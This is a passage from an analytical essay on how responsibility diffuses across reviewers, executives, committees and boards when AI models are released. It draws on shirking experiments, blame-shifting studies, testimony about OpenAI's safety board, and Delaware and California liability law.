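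Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, raised this possibility after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the United States was rushing to put more guards at nuclear facilities. He described three ways additional guards could reduce security. Guards may do less because they expect others to do the job, which he called social shirking. People may also take more risks because they feel well protected. And each new guard might be working for the attackers. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, explains this last danger with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. A second engine keeps the aircraft flying if the first stops, but each added engine could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, each additional reviewer with access to an unreleased model is one more person who might leak it.

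Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model in which one guard working alone is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends almost entirely on this assumption and changes completely if each added guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming they succeed or fail independently.

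| Guards | Each loses 15 percentage points per added guard (Sagan) | Each loses 15% of current effectiveness (Bunn) | Each loses 5% of current effectiveness (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, a sixth guard makes the whole force useless, which is hard to believe. Bunn observed that many facilities employ large guard forces, so people with experience of securing them evidently don't expect effort to collapse after a handful of guards. He also suggested that effort might rise with numbers. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, but they might stay and fight if they had enough colleagues to win. A safety reviewer who expects executives to ignore a lone objection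 might likewise work harder with allies. But neither Bunn nor Sagan had data on how quickly guards slacken. In Ghaffarzadegan's later simulation, infiltrators, rather than shirking, caused security to fall, although shirking wasted guards and made the danger from infiltrators worse.

Psychologists have directly measured how much less people check when they share a task, though in tasks much simpler than judging an AI model. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey asked 36 people, nearly all students, to run a simulated chemical plant, which included checking an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data. People who worked alone fully checked 112 of 144 diagnoses on average, while people who thought they shared the task with a partner checked 85. Counting every diagnosis that at least one member checked, pairs covered 125 on average. They would have covered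 about 137 if both members had worked independently and as hard as people did alone. The pairs' lead over single workers was not statistically significant, but the experiment had too few participants to rule out a real benefit.

The gap between the two groups also grew during the 48-minute session, as people working alone checked slightly more and people with a partner checked slightly less. The automated system never made a mistake, so nothing reminded them why the checks mattered. Reviewers at an AI company may face a similar problem if release after release causes no visible harm.

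*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) found that when people expected to be evaluated as a team, those who shared the monitoring each found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone, so a pair did no better than one person. When they expected individual feedback, they worked about as hard as people on their own, and a pair did better than one person. Having several reviewers therefore does not inevitably make each one slacken.

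All of this evidence comes from laboratories, where participants know that researchers are watching. Dietlind Cymek, who led similar research on people working with robots, acknowledged this limitation in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*. She called for field tests with skilled workers. The researchers expect motivation to drop more during long, routine shifts with little feedback.

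Some evidence from real work comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a research review, cites one set of observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of them, the second nurse already knew what the first had concluded, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, describes the process as "performative at best". The nurses had too little time, and some thought it pointless to recheck a familiar dose that had been right on previous shifts.

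Other evidence is more favourable to double-checking. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that it reduced the risk of missed doses by 30%, but also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether two checks produce fewer errors than one. Most studies in that review had not established whether the second check was independent, so they could not show whether the rule was ineffective or nurses had not followed it.

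This distinction matters for AI companies because later reviewers often start from an earlier reviewer's conclusions. In the hospital example, the committee saw only a summary of the safety group's advice. When Anthropic's board and Trust must both approve a Risk Report, they receive the same document, so an omission that misleads one body could easily mislead the other. Giving each body some of the raw test results, and asking for its view before it hears the other's, would make the checks more independent but take far more of the directors' and trustees' time.

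Another remedy is to assign each check to one person. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes a technology company where programmers sometimes sent changes to a whole team for review, so each member could assume that someone else would look. The company began assigning the change to one person chosen at random from the three most suitable reviewers, and the paper reports that this largely removed the problem. But the aim was faster reviews, and a quick review by one person may miss a fault that a second reviewer would catch.

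A company can give reviewers individual feedback without removing the second reviewer, but this is hard when nobody knows which dangers they missed. An AI company could plant known faults in some of the test reports it sends for review, then tell each reviewer which ones they missed. Bunn proposed a similar use of tests for guards. American nuclear facilities already stage mock attacks to test their defences, and he suggested using the results to find out how the size of a guard force affects its performance.

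## How executives can pass blame to boards and committees

An executive who expects a decision to be unpopular has another reason to involve a committee, because people may blame the committee instead if things go badly. Zein, Bahrami and Hertwig (2019) argue in *Shared responsibility in collective decisions* that people often decide in groups not only to decide better but also to protect themselves from regret, stress and punishment. Machiavelli advised princes to leave unpopular measures to others and to hand out favours themselves. Economists have tested both parts of his advice in experiments with strangers, and both seem to work there. In a company, an executive usually proposes the decision, and both tactics probably work less well when outsiders can see that.

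### What delegating does to blame

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) divided students in Zurich into groups of four and gave one member of each group, the decider, 20 points to distribute. A fair split gave everyone 5 points. An unfair split gave 9 each to the decider and a second person, and 1 each to the other two members, the receivers. The decider could choose either split or delegate the choice to the second person, who would gain just as much from the unfair split. Afterwards, one receiver, picked at random, could give up a point to take up to 7 points from the other members.

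The table shows the average number of points receivers took after an unfair split. The last two rows come from variations on the game.

| Who or what chose the unfair split | Taken from the decider | Taken from the second person |
|---|---|---|
| The decider | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second person, after the decider delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The second person, when the decider could only choose fairly or delegate | 1.53 | 2.85 |
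| A die with a 40% chance of an unfair result | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Deciders who delegated avoided more than two-thirds of the punishment for an unfair split, and receivers mostly punished the delegate instead. After punishment, deciders who delegated could expect 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly. Only 17% of deciders delegated when receivers could not punish anyone, but 56% did when receivers could. In a version with ten rounds, delegation became more common over time, and receivers did not learn to punish deciders more for it.

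Delegation changed whom receivers punished for the unfair split, but it did not make that split more common. The unfair split occurred in 39% of groups with delegation, compared with 38% when receivers could punish but deciders could not delegate.

Deciders could shift some blame onto a die roll, but less than onto another person. This suggests that a committee protects an executive from blame better than an automatic rule would, because people can blame the committee's members for their choice. Some businesses have openly sold such protection. Bartling and Fischbacher quote the McShane Group, which supplied temporary executives to troubled companies. It advertised that these executives could make the unpopular decisions and move on, leaving the permanent leadership "untainted".

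### Who made the bad outcome more likely

Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people assign blame according to how much each person's choice raised the probability of the bad outcome. Observers estimate that increase using their beliefs about how people usually behave in that situation. Each person's responsibility is their share of the total increase that people caused. Someone who lowered the probability has no responsibility, and nobody is responsible if the bad outcome doesn't happen.

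In the experiment, for example, the probability of an unfair split was 39% before anyone chose, because 17% of deciders chose it themselves and another 22% delegated to someone who chose it. Delegating raised the probability by about 1 percentage point, to 40%, because 40% of delegates chose unfairly. A delegate who then chose the unfair split raised it by 60 points, to 100%. A decider who delegated therefore accounts for 1/61 of the total increase, about 2%, and the delegate for 60/61, about 98%.

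Let *a* be the proportion of deciders who choose unfairly themselves, *d* the proportion who delegate, and *b* the proportion of delegates who choose unfairly. The decider's share after delegating is (*b* − *a* − *db*)/(1 − *a* − *db*), or zero if *b* is less than *a* + *db*.

This measure explained 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 29% for a measure of how unkind each person's intention was and 21% for one based only on the outcome. But it underestimates how much receivers punished deciders. When a delegate chose unfairly, receivers took about a quarter of the points they deducted from the pair from the decider, much more than 2%. Bartling and Fischbacher point out that the decider could have guaranteed a fair split and chose not to.

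Under this measure, how much blame an executive can shift to a committee depends on the committee's reputation. Suppose observers expect an executive with a risky model to release it without asking anyone in 20% of cases, and to refer it to a committee in 50%. If they expect the committee to approve 40% of what it receives, the probability of release is 40%, and the referral doesn't change it. The committee therefore gets all the blame if it approves the release. If they expect the committee to approve 90%, the probability starts at 65%, rises to 90% with the referral and reaches 100% with the approval. The referral accounts for 25 of those 35 percentage points, so the executive gets 71% of the blame. The most useful committee for shifting blame is therefore one that outsiders believe is independent but that nearly always approves.

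Real observers may be less discerning than this. In the experiment reported in *Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary*, delegating made a fair outcome impossible, so the intermediary could not be responsible for the unfairness under Bartling and Fischbacher's measure. Yet deciders who acted selfishly through the intermediary received less punishment and earned more than those who did so directly, and the intermediary received more punishment. An executive could exploit this by ruling out a longer delay and then asking a committee to choose between launching on Tuesday and launching on Friday. Many people would take the committee's choice of date as approval of the launch.

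Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022), in *Receiving Credit*, tested the other half of Machiavelli's advice by letting receivers give points to the others. Deciders who chose the fair split themselves received 3.24 points on average. When they delegated and the delegate chose it, they received 2.13 and the delegate 3.16. Argenton and colleagues also repeated the punishment experiment online and found the same pattern as in Zurich, which is reassuring because the main version of the Zurich experiment had only 36 deciders.

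An executive who wanted to benefit from both effects would announce safe decisions personally and send doubtful ones to a committee. This is a reason for the company to set in advance which decisions go to the committee, rather than let the executive choose each time.

Having someone else announce an unfair decision doesn't seem to help the person who made it. Garofalo and Rott found in *Shifting Blame?* that when there was room to shift blame, receivers punished both the decider and the spokesperson more if the spokesperson delivered the news. The paper attributes this to how the spokespeople delivered it.

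### When people blame the proposer

An executive who takes a model to a board usually recommends releasing it, unlike deciders in the delegation experiments, who hand over the choice without recommending anything. People readily blame whoever made the proposal.

Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson, in *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers*, gave five people unequal numbers of votes and had one of them propose how to divide money between the five and a larger group of recipients. The recipients knew that a majority had accepted the proposal but not how each person had voted, which is about as much as the public usually knows about a board's decision. They could then punish each of the five separately at no cost, and they mainly punished the proposer and the person with the most votes. The evidence that they targeted people with a veto was weak.

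The results are less consistent when recipients can see every vote. In a 2015 experiment by Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy, three people voted in turn, and recipients punished the pivotal voter most. *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation* (Kraus, 2026) reports a modified version with 270 people in Hamburg. There, the first person to vote for the unfair split lost more points on average than the pivotal voter (2.30 versus 1.82).

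Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues (2022), in *Blame and Praise*, studied groups of five voters. When recipients could only punish, they punished the pivotal voter most and did not single out the first voter. Caputo and Duch (2024), in *Pivotal Decision Maker, Agenda Power and Collective Responsibility Attribution*, let one of three voters choose the options for the group's vote. Recipients punished that person heavily for proposing unfair options, but whether a voter was pivotal made little difference to the punishment.

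The experimental results are more consistent for people who vote against a bad outcome. In Kraus's experiment, recipients took an average of 0.14 points from people who voted for the fair split and 1.89 from people who voted for the unfair one. A director who opposes a dangerous release therefore has good reason to want their vote recorded.

Staying silent may not offer the same protection. In Kraus's experiment, the computer preselected one option and recorded it as the vote of anyone who did nothing for 30 seconds. Preselection had no clear effect on punishment after accounting for how each person had voted and whether that vote came first or was pivotal. Committee members who let a release through by not objecting will probably get some blame for it.

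These findings suggest that a committee's approval may deflect fairly little blame from an executive if outsiders know that the executive proposed the release and pressed for it. Approval should deflect more when outsiders hear about it but not the recommendation, though the experiments can't show how much more. Averages also hide large differences between people. In Anselm and colleagues' experiment, about half of the recipients who could only punish did so little or not at all.

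### How an executive could use a committee

Participants in most of these experiments knew the rules and what each choice would lead to. In a company, executives often control what a committee learns, and may have some say over whether it must be consulted.

The simplest way to misuse a committee is to ask for its approval while giving it only part of the information. Suppose the head of product in the hospital example had known that two filters were missing, but had told the committee only that the safety group found the release acceptable with four filters. The committee would have approved a safer release than the one that took place, but the head of product could still say that the committee had approved the release.

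Bartling and Fischbacher's measure offers a rough way to divide responsibility in such a case. If the committee would have approved 40% of such releases knowing all the facts but approves 90% without them, the omission raised the probability of release by 50 percentage points, and the vote to approve raised it by the remaining 10. The person who left out the facts is then responsible for five-sixths of the increase. But outsiders can reach this conclusion only if they find out about the omission. Until then, the committee appears to have made the choice.

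An executive can also describe advice as though it were consent. "The safety group reviewed this model" is true whether the group supported the release, opposed it or asked for further tests that nobody ran. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise, so saying that it reviewed a model would not show whether it supported the release. Listeners who don't know that its role is advisory could easily assume that it had agreed.

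An executive who wants to avoid a review may benefit most from unclear jurisdiction. Companies often have to decide whether an update, a limited trial or a launch by a business partner counts as a release. If the rules don't settle this, an executive can treat a doubtful case as outside the committee's authority and say another department agreed. The legal department is a convenient choice because few employees will ask to see its advice. If the model later causes harm, the committee can say nobody consulted it, the lawyers can say they answered a narrower question, and the executive can say the lawyers cleared it.

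Any of these can also happen by accident. Summaries have to leave something out, and busy people misremember which body approved what. A single false statement about an approval is therefore weak evidence of blame shifting, but repeated mistakes that all make a release easier are much stronger evidence.

### Directors who say that nobody told them

Directors can in turn shift blame to executives by saying that the executives withheld information from them. This claim is attractive because it moves attention from the directors' oversight to the executives' honesty. It is often a fair moral excuse, whatever protection company law gives directors for relying on what executives tell them. If almost any careful board would have approved the decision given the same information, the directors' votes added little to the risk.

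The excuse gets weaker once directors have reason to doubt their source. A board that catches a chief executive making a false statement about a safety review can ask the reviewers to report to it directly. If it keeps relying on the chief executive's summaries, it accepts some of the risk that one of them will be false.

### The joint safety board at OpenAI

Events at OpenAI in 2022 and 2023 show how hard it can be to tell who is shifting blame to whom. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. Some accounts call it a safety committee and others a deployment safety board, apparently meaning the same body. The evidence about it comes partly from journalists' accounts of private events and partly from sworn testimony in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI's leaders and Microsoft of betraying the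 organisation's nonprofit mission.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. If this unsworn account is right, Altman told the directors that two changes had passed a safety review when they had not, though he may have been mistaken about where the reviews stood.

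The same article reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and that Altman did not tell the directors. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports testimony from a witness named Campbell that GPT-4 was used in India before the safety board had reviewed it. That testimony doesn't establish what Altman knew at the time. TechCrunch calls the episode a deployment, while the first article calls it a test. The difference matters because people at Microsoft could have believed in good faith that a test did not need a review designed for releases.

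Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most direct evidence about Altman. In a video deposition, she said he had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she replied "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She also testified that she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had been the company's general counsel. The model was identified as GPT-4 Turbo by the New Yorker, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, and not in this sworn testimony.

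If Murati is right, Altman credited the lawyers with a decision they had not made, and the model could then have skipped its safety review without any executive openly taking responsibility. A more innocent explanation is that the lawyers said something qualified and Altman simplified it. Murati's answer concerned what she understood to be true, and the lawyers' actual advice would be better evidence than either person's memory. But she checked with Kwon, which supports her account because she was not relying only on her impression of Altman.

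OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was trustworthy, he said, "I believe so". He also said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not told the truth. OpenAI argued that Musk had sued mainly to damage a competitor of his own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

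Musk's motive is a good reason to be wary of how his lawyers selected and presented evidence, but it doesn't make Murati's testimony false. She was not simply on Musk's side, since she also recalled him "creating chaos" among OpenAI's top executives.

Toner's testimony offers Altman some indirect help. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that Toner described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash." If its early methods were slapdash, it would have been easier for people to make honest mistakes about what the board had approved or needed to approve, and easier for someone to mislead others about either.

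### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. When announcing the decision, the board said he had not been consistently candid with it, but gave no examples. He returned within days, after the directors failed to persuade executives and employees that the company should replace him.

The directors had used their strongest power to hold Altman to account, but they gave the people affected no explanation they could check. Employees had to choose between an accusation with no evidence and whatever they heard from colleagues. According to Piedmont Exedra, Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, testified that the board heard reports of Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup". Her testimony is sworn evidence that the directors heard these reports, but it is only hearsay about the calls.

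A fuller explanation emerged under oath two and a half years later. Toner testified that the dismissal had no single cause and that Altman had resisted the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). McCauley said Altman had not been forthcoming with the board and described a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, and also testified about a memo he had written and his later reversal.

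The directors were in effect saying that Altman, the chief executive, had not told them what they needed to know. Several people who had worked closely with him supported this, which makes it more credible than one director's complaint. But these people had discussed him with each other before the dismissal, so their accounts are not fully independent.

Sutskever spent a year considering his concerns, which is awkward for the board. He could have pressed for the joint safety board to report directly to OpenAI's directors, even if he lacked the votes to remove the chief executive. McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board was exercising meaningful oversight of the company. Altman's alleged lack of candour would explain only some of the board's weak oversight.

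Altman's argument against Musk drew on the danger of giving one person control. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk wanted to control OpenAI and pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla. That danger is a good argument for a strong board, but Toner testified that Altman resisted one.

The trial also included a dispute over what a board's approval proves. Musk objected to OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, but *Disappearing Emails*, ppb1701's personal blog about the trial, reports that Shivon Zilis, a director close to Musk, had voted for it. Her vote makes it harder to argue that the deal bypassed the board, but it does not show that Musk consented, because she voted as an OpenAI director and not as his representative.

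An advisory jury sided with OpenAI against Musk, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled Murati or the directors, because Musk's claims were about OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Kolter's testimony at the same trial suggests that OpenAI's present safety committee has more control over releases than the joint board had in these disputes. The joint board's list of approvals and the lawyers' written advice, if they exist, would do more to settle the disputes than further testimony could.

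## Whom the law can hold liable for a shared decision

Blaming a committee may protect an executive's reputation, but it does not determine who owes the hospitals money. Under American law, the company is much more likely to pay for a harmful release than the people who approved it. Directors who honestly relied on others have strong protection, and the company or its insurer usually covers any costs they still face.

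Suppose the company in the hospital example is incorporated in Delaware and has its offices in California, like OpenAI and Anthropic. After the attack, different people could take legal action against different parts of the approval chain.

| Who can act | Against whom | What they can seek |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and patients | The company, and individuals who took part in the wrong | Compensation |
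| Shareholders suing on the company's behalf | Directors and officers | Money for the company |
| People who bought shares in a public offering | The company, its directors and whoever signed the offering documents | Losses caused by false statements |
| State attorneys general | The company, and the directors of a nonprofit that controls it | Penalties and court orders |
| Whoever appointed them | Executives and directors | Dismissal, usually without proving any legal wrong |
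| Prosecutors | The company, and individuals who committed a crime | Fines or prison |

### What the hospitals could claim

The hospitals would probably sue the company first, because it has the most money and an employer has to pay for harm its employees carelessly cause in their work. The hospitals would then not need to prove whether the engineering manager or the head of product was more at fault.

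The company would argue that criminals caused the shutdown, so the hospitals would still have to show that the company could have foreseen such misuse. The safety group's request for four filters would help them show this. California courts also rarely award damages for carelessness that cost someone only income, so an injured patient would have a stronger claim than a hospital that only had to cancel operations.

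Employees who personally commit a wrong can be liable as well, even if they were acting for their employer. Directors are not liable just for sitting on a board, but the California Supreme Court allowed a claim against the directors of a residents' association in *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). After a burglary, a resident installed extra lights outside her home. The directors ordered her to remove them, and a criminal attacked her in the dark. The court held that directors can be personally liable if they knew or should have known of a danger under their control and carelessly failed to act. Under this rule, a committee member who had read that two filters were missing might be liable, but one who saw only the summary of the safety group's advice probably would not be.

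### Lawsuits that name AI executives

Several plaintiffs have tried to hold executives liable in this way. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT sued Sam Altman as well as the company. They alleged that he had hurried the release of GPT-4o and overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing. OpenAI denies that it caused the death. The parents also sued ten unnamed employees who had allegedly helped to bypass safety tests, and ten unnamed investors. Such placeholders are one way plaintiffs deal with the problem of many hands when they believe somebody took part in a decision but cannot yet identify that person.

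Altman was also a defendant in a suit that the parents of Bowen Wan filed in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT helped their daughter reduce her daily dose of an epilepsy drug from 400 milligrams to zero before she died, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). No court has examined whether stopping the drug contributed to her death.

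Most of the growing litigation targets the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints from mid-October, eight of them by state attorneys general who filed separately but shared lawyers. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation, announced three new suits against OpenAI the same week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

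No known judgment has made an AI executive personally pay for harm done by a model. A case against the chatbot company Character.AI named its two founders, but it settled in January 2026 before a court decided whether they were liable. Naming an executive can still help a plaintiff who expects the company to pay. In California, a company owes punitive damages for an employee's misconduct only if an officer, director or senior manager committed, authorised or approved it. A plaintiff who cannot find out who approved a release may therefore recover less, even from the company.

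### Why directors seldom pay for carelessness

The company's shareholders could also sue, because the attack would probably cost the company money. They would normally bring a derivative suit, in which they sue directors or officers on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Since the claim belongs to the company, they must first ask the board to sue, or show that too many directors are compromised to decide fairly. The hospitals cannot bring such a suit unless they own shares.

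Delaware boards act collectively, normally by a majority vote at a meeting. A single director has no general power to stop a release, but a court examines each director's liability separately. In a 2004 case about the buyout of Emerging Communications, a Delaware judge held one outside director liable for approving an unfair price because his expertise gave him reason to know it was unfair. The judge did not find other outside directors liable, though they had voted the same way. Delaware's statute on unlawful dividends lets a director escape liability by having a dissent entered in the minutes. Recipients in Kraus's experiment likewise spared people who had voted against the unfair split.

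Courts in Delaware also defer to business decisions. Under the business judgement rule, they presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. Shareholders can overcome this presumption by proving, for example, a conflict of interest or gross negligence in gathering information, but not just by showing that a release turned out badly.

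In the famous case *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors lost this protection. The directors of Trans Union had agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and without studying any document about the price. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent. The decision alarmed directors, and the next year the state legislature allowed companies to exempt directors in their charters from paying damages for negligence, including gross negligence.

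A clause in a company's charter can protect directors from paying damages for a poorly informed decision, but not for disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of the law. Since 2022, the clause can also protect certain senior officers, but only against claims that shareholders bring in their own name. Officers can still be held liable in derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, and a head of product may be too junior for the clause to apply.

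Even without such a clause, Section 141(e) of Delaware's company law also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees and board committees. They can also rely on outside experts if they reasonably believe that the subject is within the expert's competence and that the company chose the expert with reasonable care. The committee in the hospital example relied on a summary of its safety group's advice, which is close to the kind of reliance the legislature meant to protect.

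This rule is sensible because part-time directors could not otherwise oversee a large company. But each additional person between the engineers and the board is another person the directors can reasonably say they relied on. Like the moral excuse, the legal protection weakens if a director knew the source was unreliable. The section covers only directors, so an executive who relies on a subordinate's bad report has no equivalent protection in the statute.

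### The duty to set up a reporting system and heed it

Directors can still owe damages if they make no real attempt to oversee the company. This duty is named after Caremark, a health-care company accused of illegally paying doctors to refer patients. In 1996, Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes about the state's companies, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure a reasonable reporting system exists. The state's Supreme Court confirmed the duty in 2006 and said directors breach it if they fail to set up any such system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it, for instance by disregarding serious warnings, or "red flags". Both breaches count as disloyalty, so a company's charter cannot protect directors from damages for either.

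These claims are hard to win, but directors have lost some important early rulings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had been linked to three deaths. Managers had received test results showing contamination, but the board had no committee for food safety and no rule requiring managers to report such results. In 2021 a court let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

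The hospital case would probably fail. The directors had set up a system, with a safety group that advised a board committee, and nobody told them that two filters were missing. A system can satisfy the law even if it fails when it is most needed, provided the directors tried honestly to make it work. An internal test like the ones that led to the Hugging Face break-in is harder to judge, because a company can have a good reporting system for releases but none for what happens before them. Under *Marchand*, shareholders could argue that this gap matters if the missing reports concern the central danger of the business.

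Another obstacle is that Delaware judges usually treat this as a duty to keep the company from breaking the law, and are reluctant to extend it to ordinary business risk. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach thousands of its customers. The judge stressed that the directors had not let the company break the law and that outside criminals had done the damage. A frontier AI company's directors would make the same argument about the hospitals.

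California's SB 53 may weaken that argument. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. The penalty is small for such a company, and the attorney general would seek it from the company rather than from a director. But if directors knowingly let the company ignore its framework, shareholders can now argue that the directors permitted illegal conduct and did not merely take a risk.

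In January 2023, the Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to officers in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the head of human resources at McDonald's, had consciously ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment, as Millard, Frank and colleagues explain in *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Derivative Claims*. Fairhurst argued that only directors owed this duty. The judge disagreed, partly because a board cannot receive timely information unless officers gather it and pass it on.

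Lawyers disagreed about how new the ruling was. Micheletti (2023), in *The Court of Chancery Holds That Corporate Officers, Like Directors, Owe a Duty*, called it a finding "as a matter of first impression", meaning that no Delaware court had decided the point before. O'Melveny's *Officer Oversight Liability* (2023) described it as a clarification of existing law that many lawyers had expected. Both can be true, since a court can be the first to announce a rule that lawyers already assumed.

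The duty usually extends only to an officer's own area, although a chief executive's area is the whole company. The duty helps with the loss of warnings described earlier, because an officer who understands a danger and deliberately keeps it from the board may now owe damages. But shareholders must prove bad faith, not just carelessness. The head of product who did not ask about the filters would probably not be liable unless shareholders could show that they deliberately avoided finding out. Delaware law excuses some negligent ignorance that Thompson would count against an official.

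Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that the court dismissed the whole McDonald's case less than two months later, so the shareholders recovered nothing. The directors had responded to the warnings, and they were independent enough to decide whether the company should sue Fairhurst. An officer who has breached a duty can therefore face no lawsuit if the board prefers not to bring one.

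### Who can enforce a promise to benefit the public

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its directors must balance interests that include those of people materially affected by the company's conduct. This duty does not give the hospitals' patients a claim.

Under Delaware's statute, the public benefit named in a company's charter does not give its directors a duty to the public. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The courts defer to any informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes that this legal form does not make directors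 "directly accountable to other stakeholders", and gives that as a reason for creating the Trust.

The Trust is not directly accountable to those stakeholders either. The agreement that governs it became public with the October filing, and *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes who can enforce it. To sue, outside shareholders must have held at least 10% of a defined class of voting shares continuously for a year, and must keep that much until the lawsuit ends. Nobody who first bought shares in the November 2026 listing can qualify before November 2027. Anthropic's large business partners may not qualify either, because most of them hold non-voting shares.

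Trustees who vote, the company, and the founders' jointly owned company can each enforce the agreement separately. If the Trust neglected its duties in a way that suited the founders, they would have the least reason to sue, even though they are among those who could do so most easily. The founders could also sue trustees they considered too strict.

Trustees personally risk little money. Delaware law lets a trust agreement excuse trustees from liability for almost anything short of wilful misconduct. A patient harmed by an attack on a hospital would also struggle to show that a trustee had caused it by choosing a director. For most trustees, the more realistic penalties are a court order, a damaged reputation or the other trustees' refusal to give them another one-year term.

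The directors of the OpenAI Foundation must pursue the nonprofit's purpose, and an attorney general can ask a court to enforce that duty. If directors divert the nonprofit's assets or seriously abuse their position, the court could order them to repay money and might remove them. The 2025 agreements add safety commitments that the attorneys general can also enforce. But an honest mistake about a model is unlikely to count as abuse, and federal law protects unpaid nonprofit directors from most claims of ordinary negligence. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, so an attorney general has no comparable authority over its Trust or board, though any state can sue the company for breaking that state's laws.

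### Who pays when an individual loses

Even directors and officers who lose or settle a case seldom pay from their own savings. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists indemnification and severance contracts among the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's October filing. An indemnification contract obliges a company to cover legal costs that its directors or officers incur through their work. Such contracts commonly require the company to cover as much as the law permits and to advance the money while the case is still going on.

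Under Delaware law, a company can pay an individual's legal fees, damages and settlements in a suit by outsiders if the person acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was not against the company's interests. In a derivative suit, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, it can generally pay only legal expenses, because otherwise the company would be paying damages to itself. Insurance can cover the rest. If the hospitals sued the head of product and won, the company could probably pay. If shareholders proved in a derivative suit that a director had acted in bad faith, the director or an insurer would have to pay.

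In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), the legal scholars Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner reported finding only 13 cases in about 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal fees themselves. The threat of paying compensation is therefore a weak reason for a director to read a safety report more carefully. Directors who are sued still lose time and reputation, and may have to explain their emails under oath.

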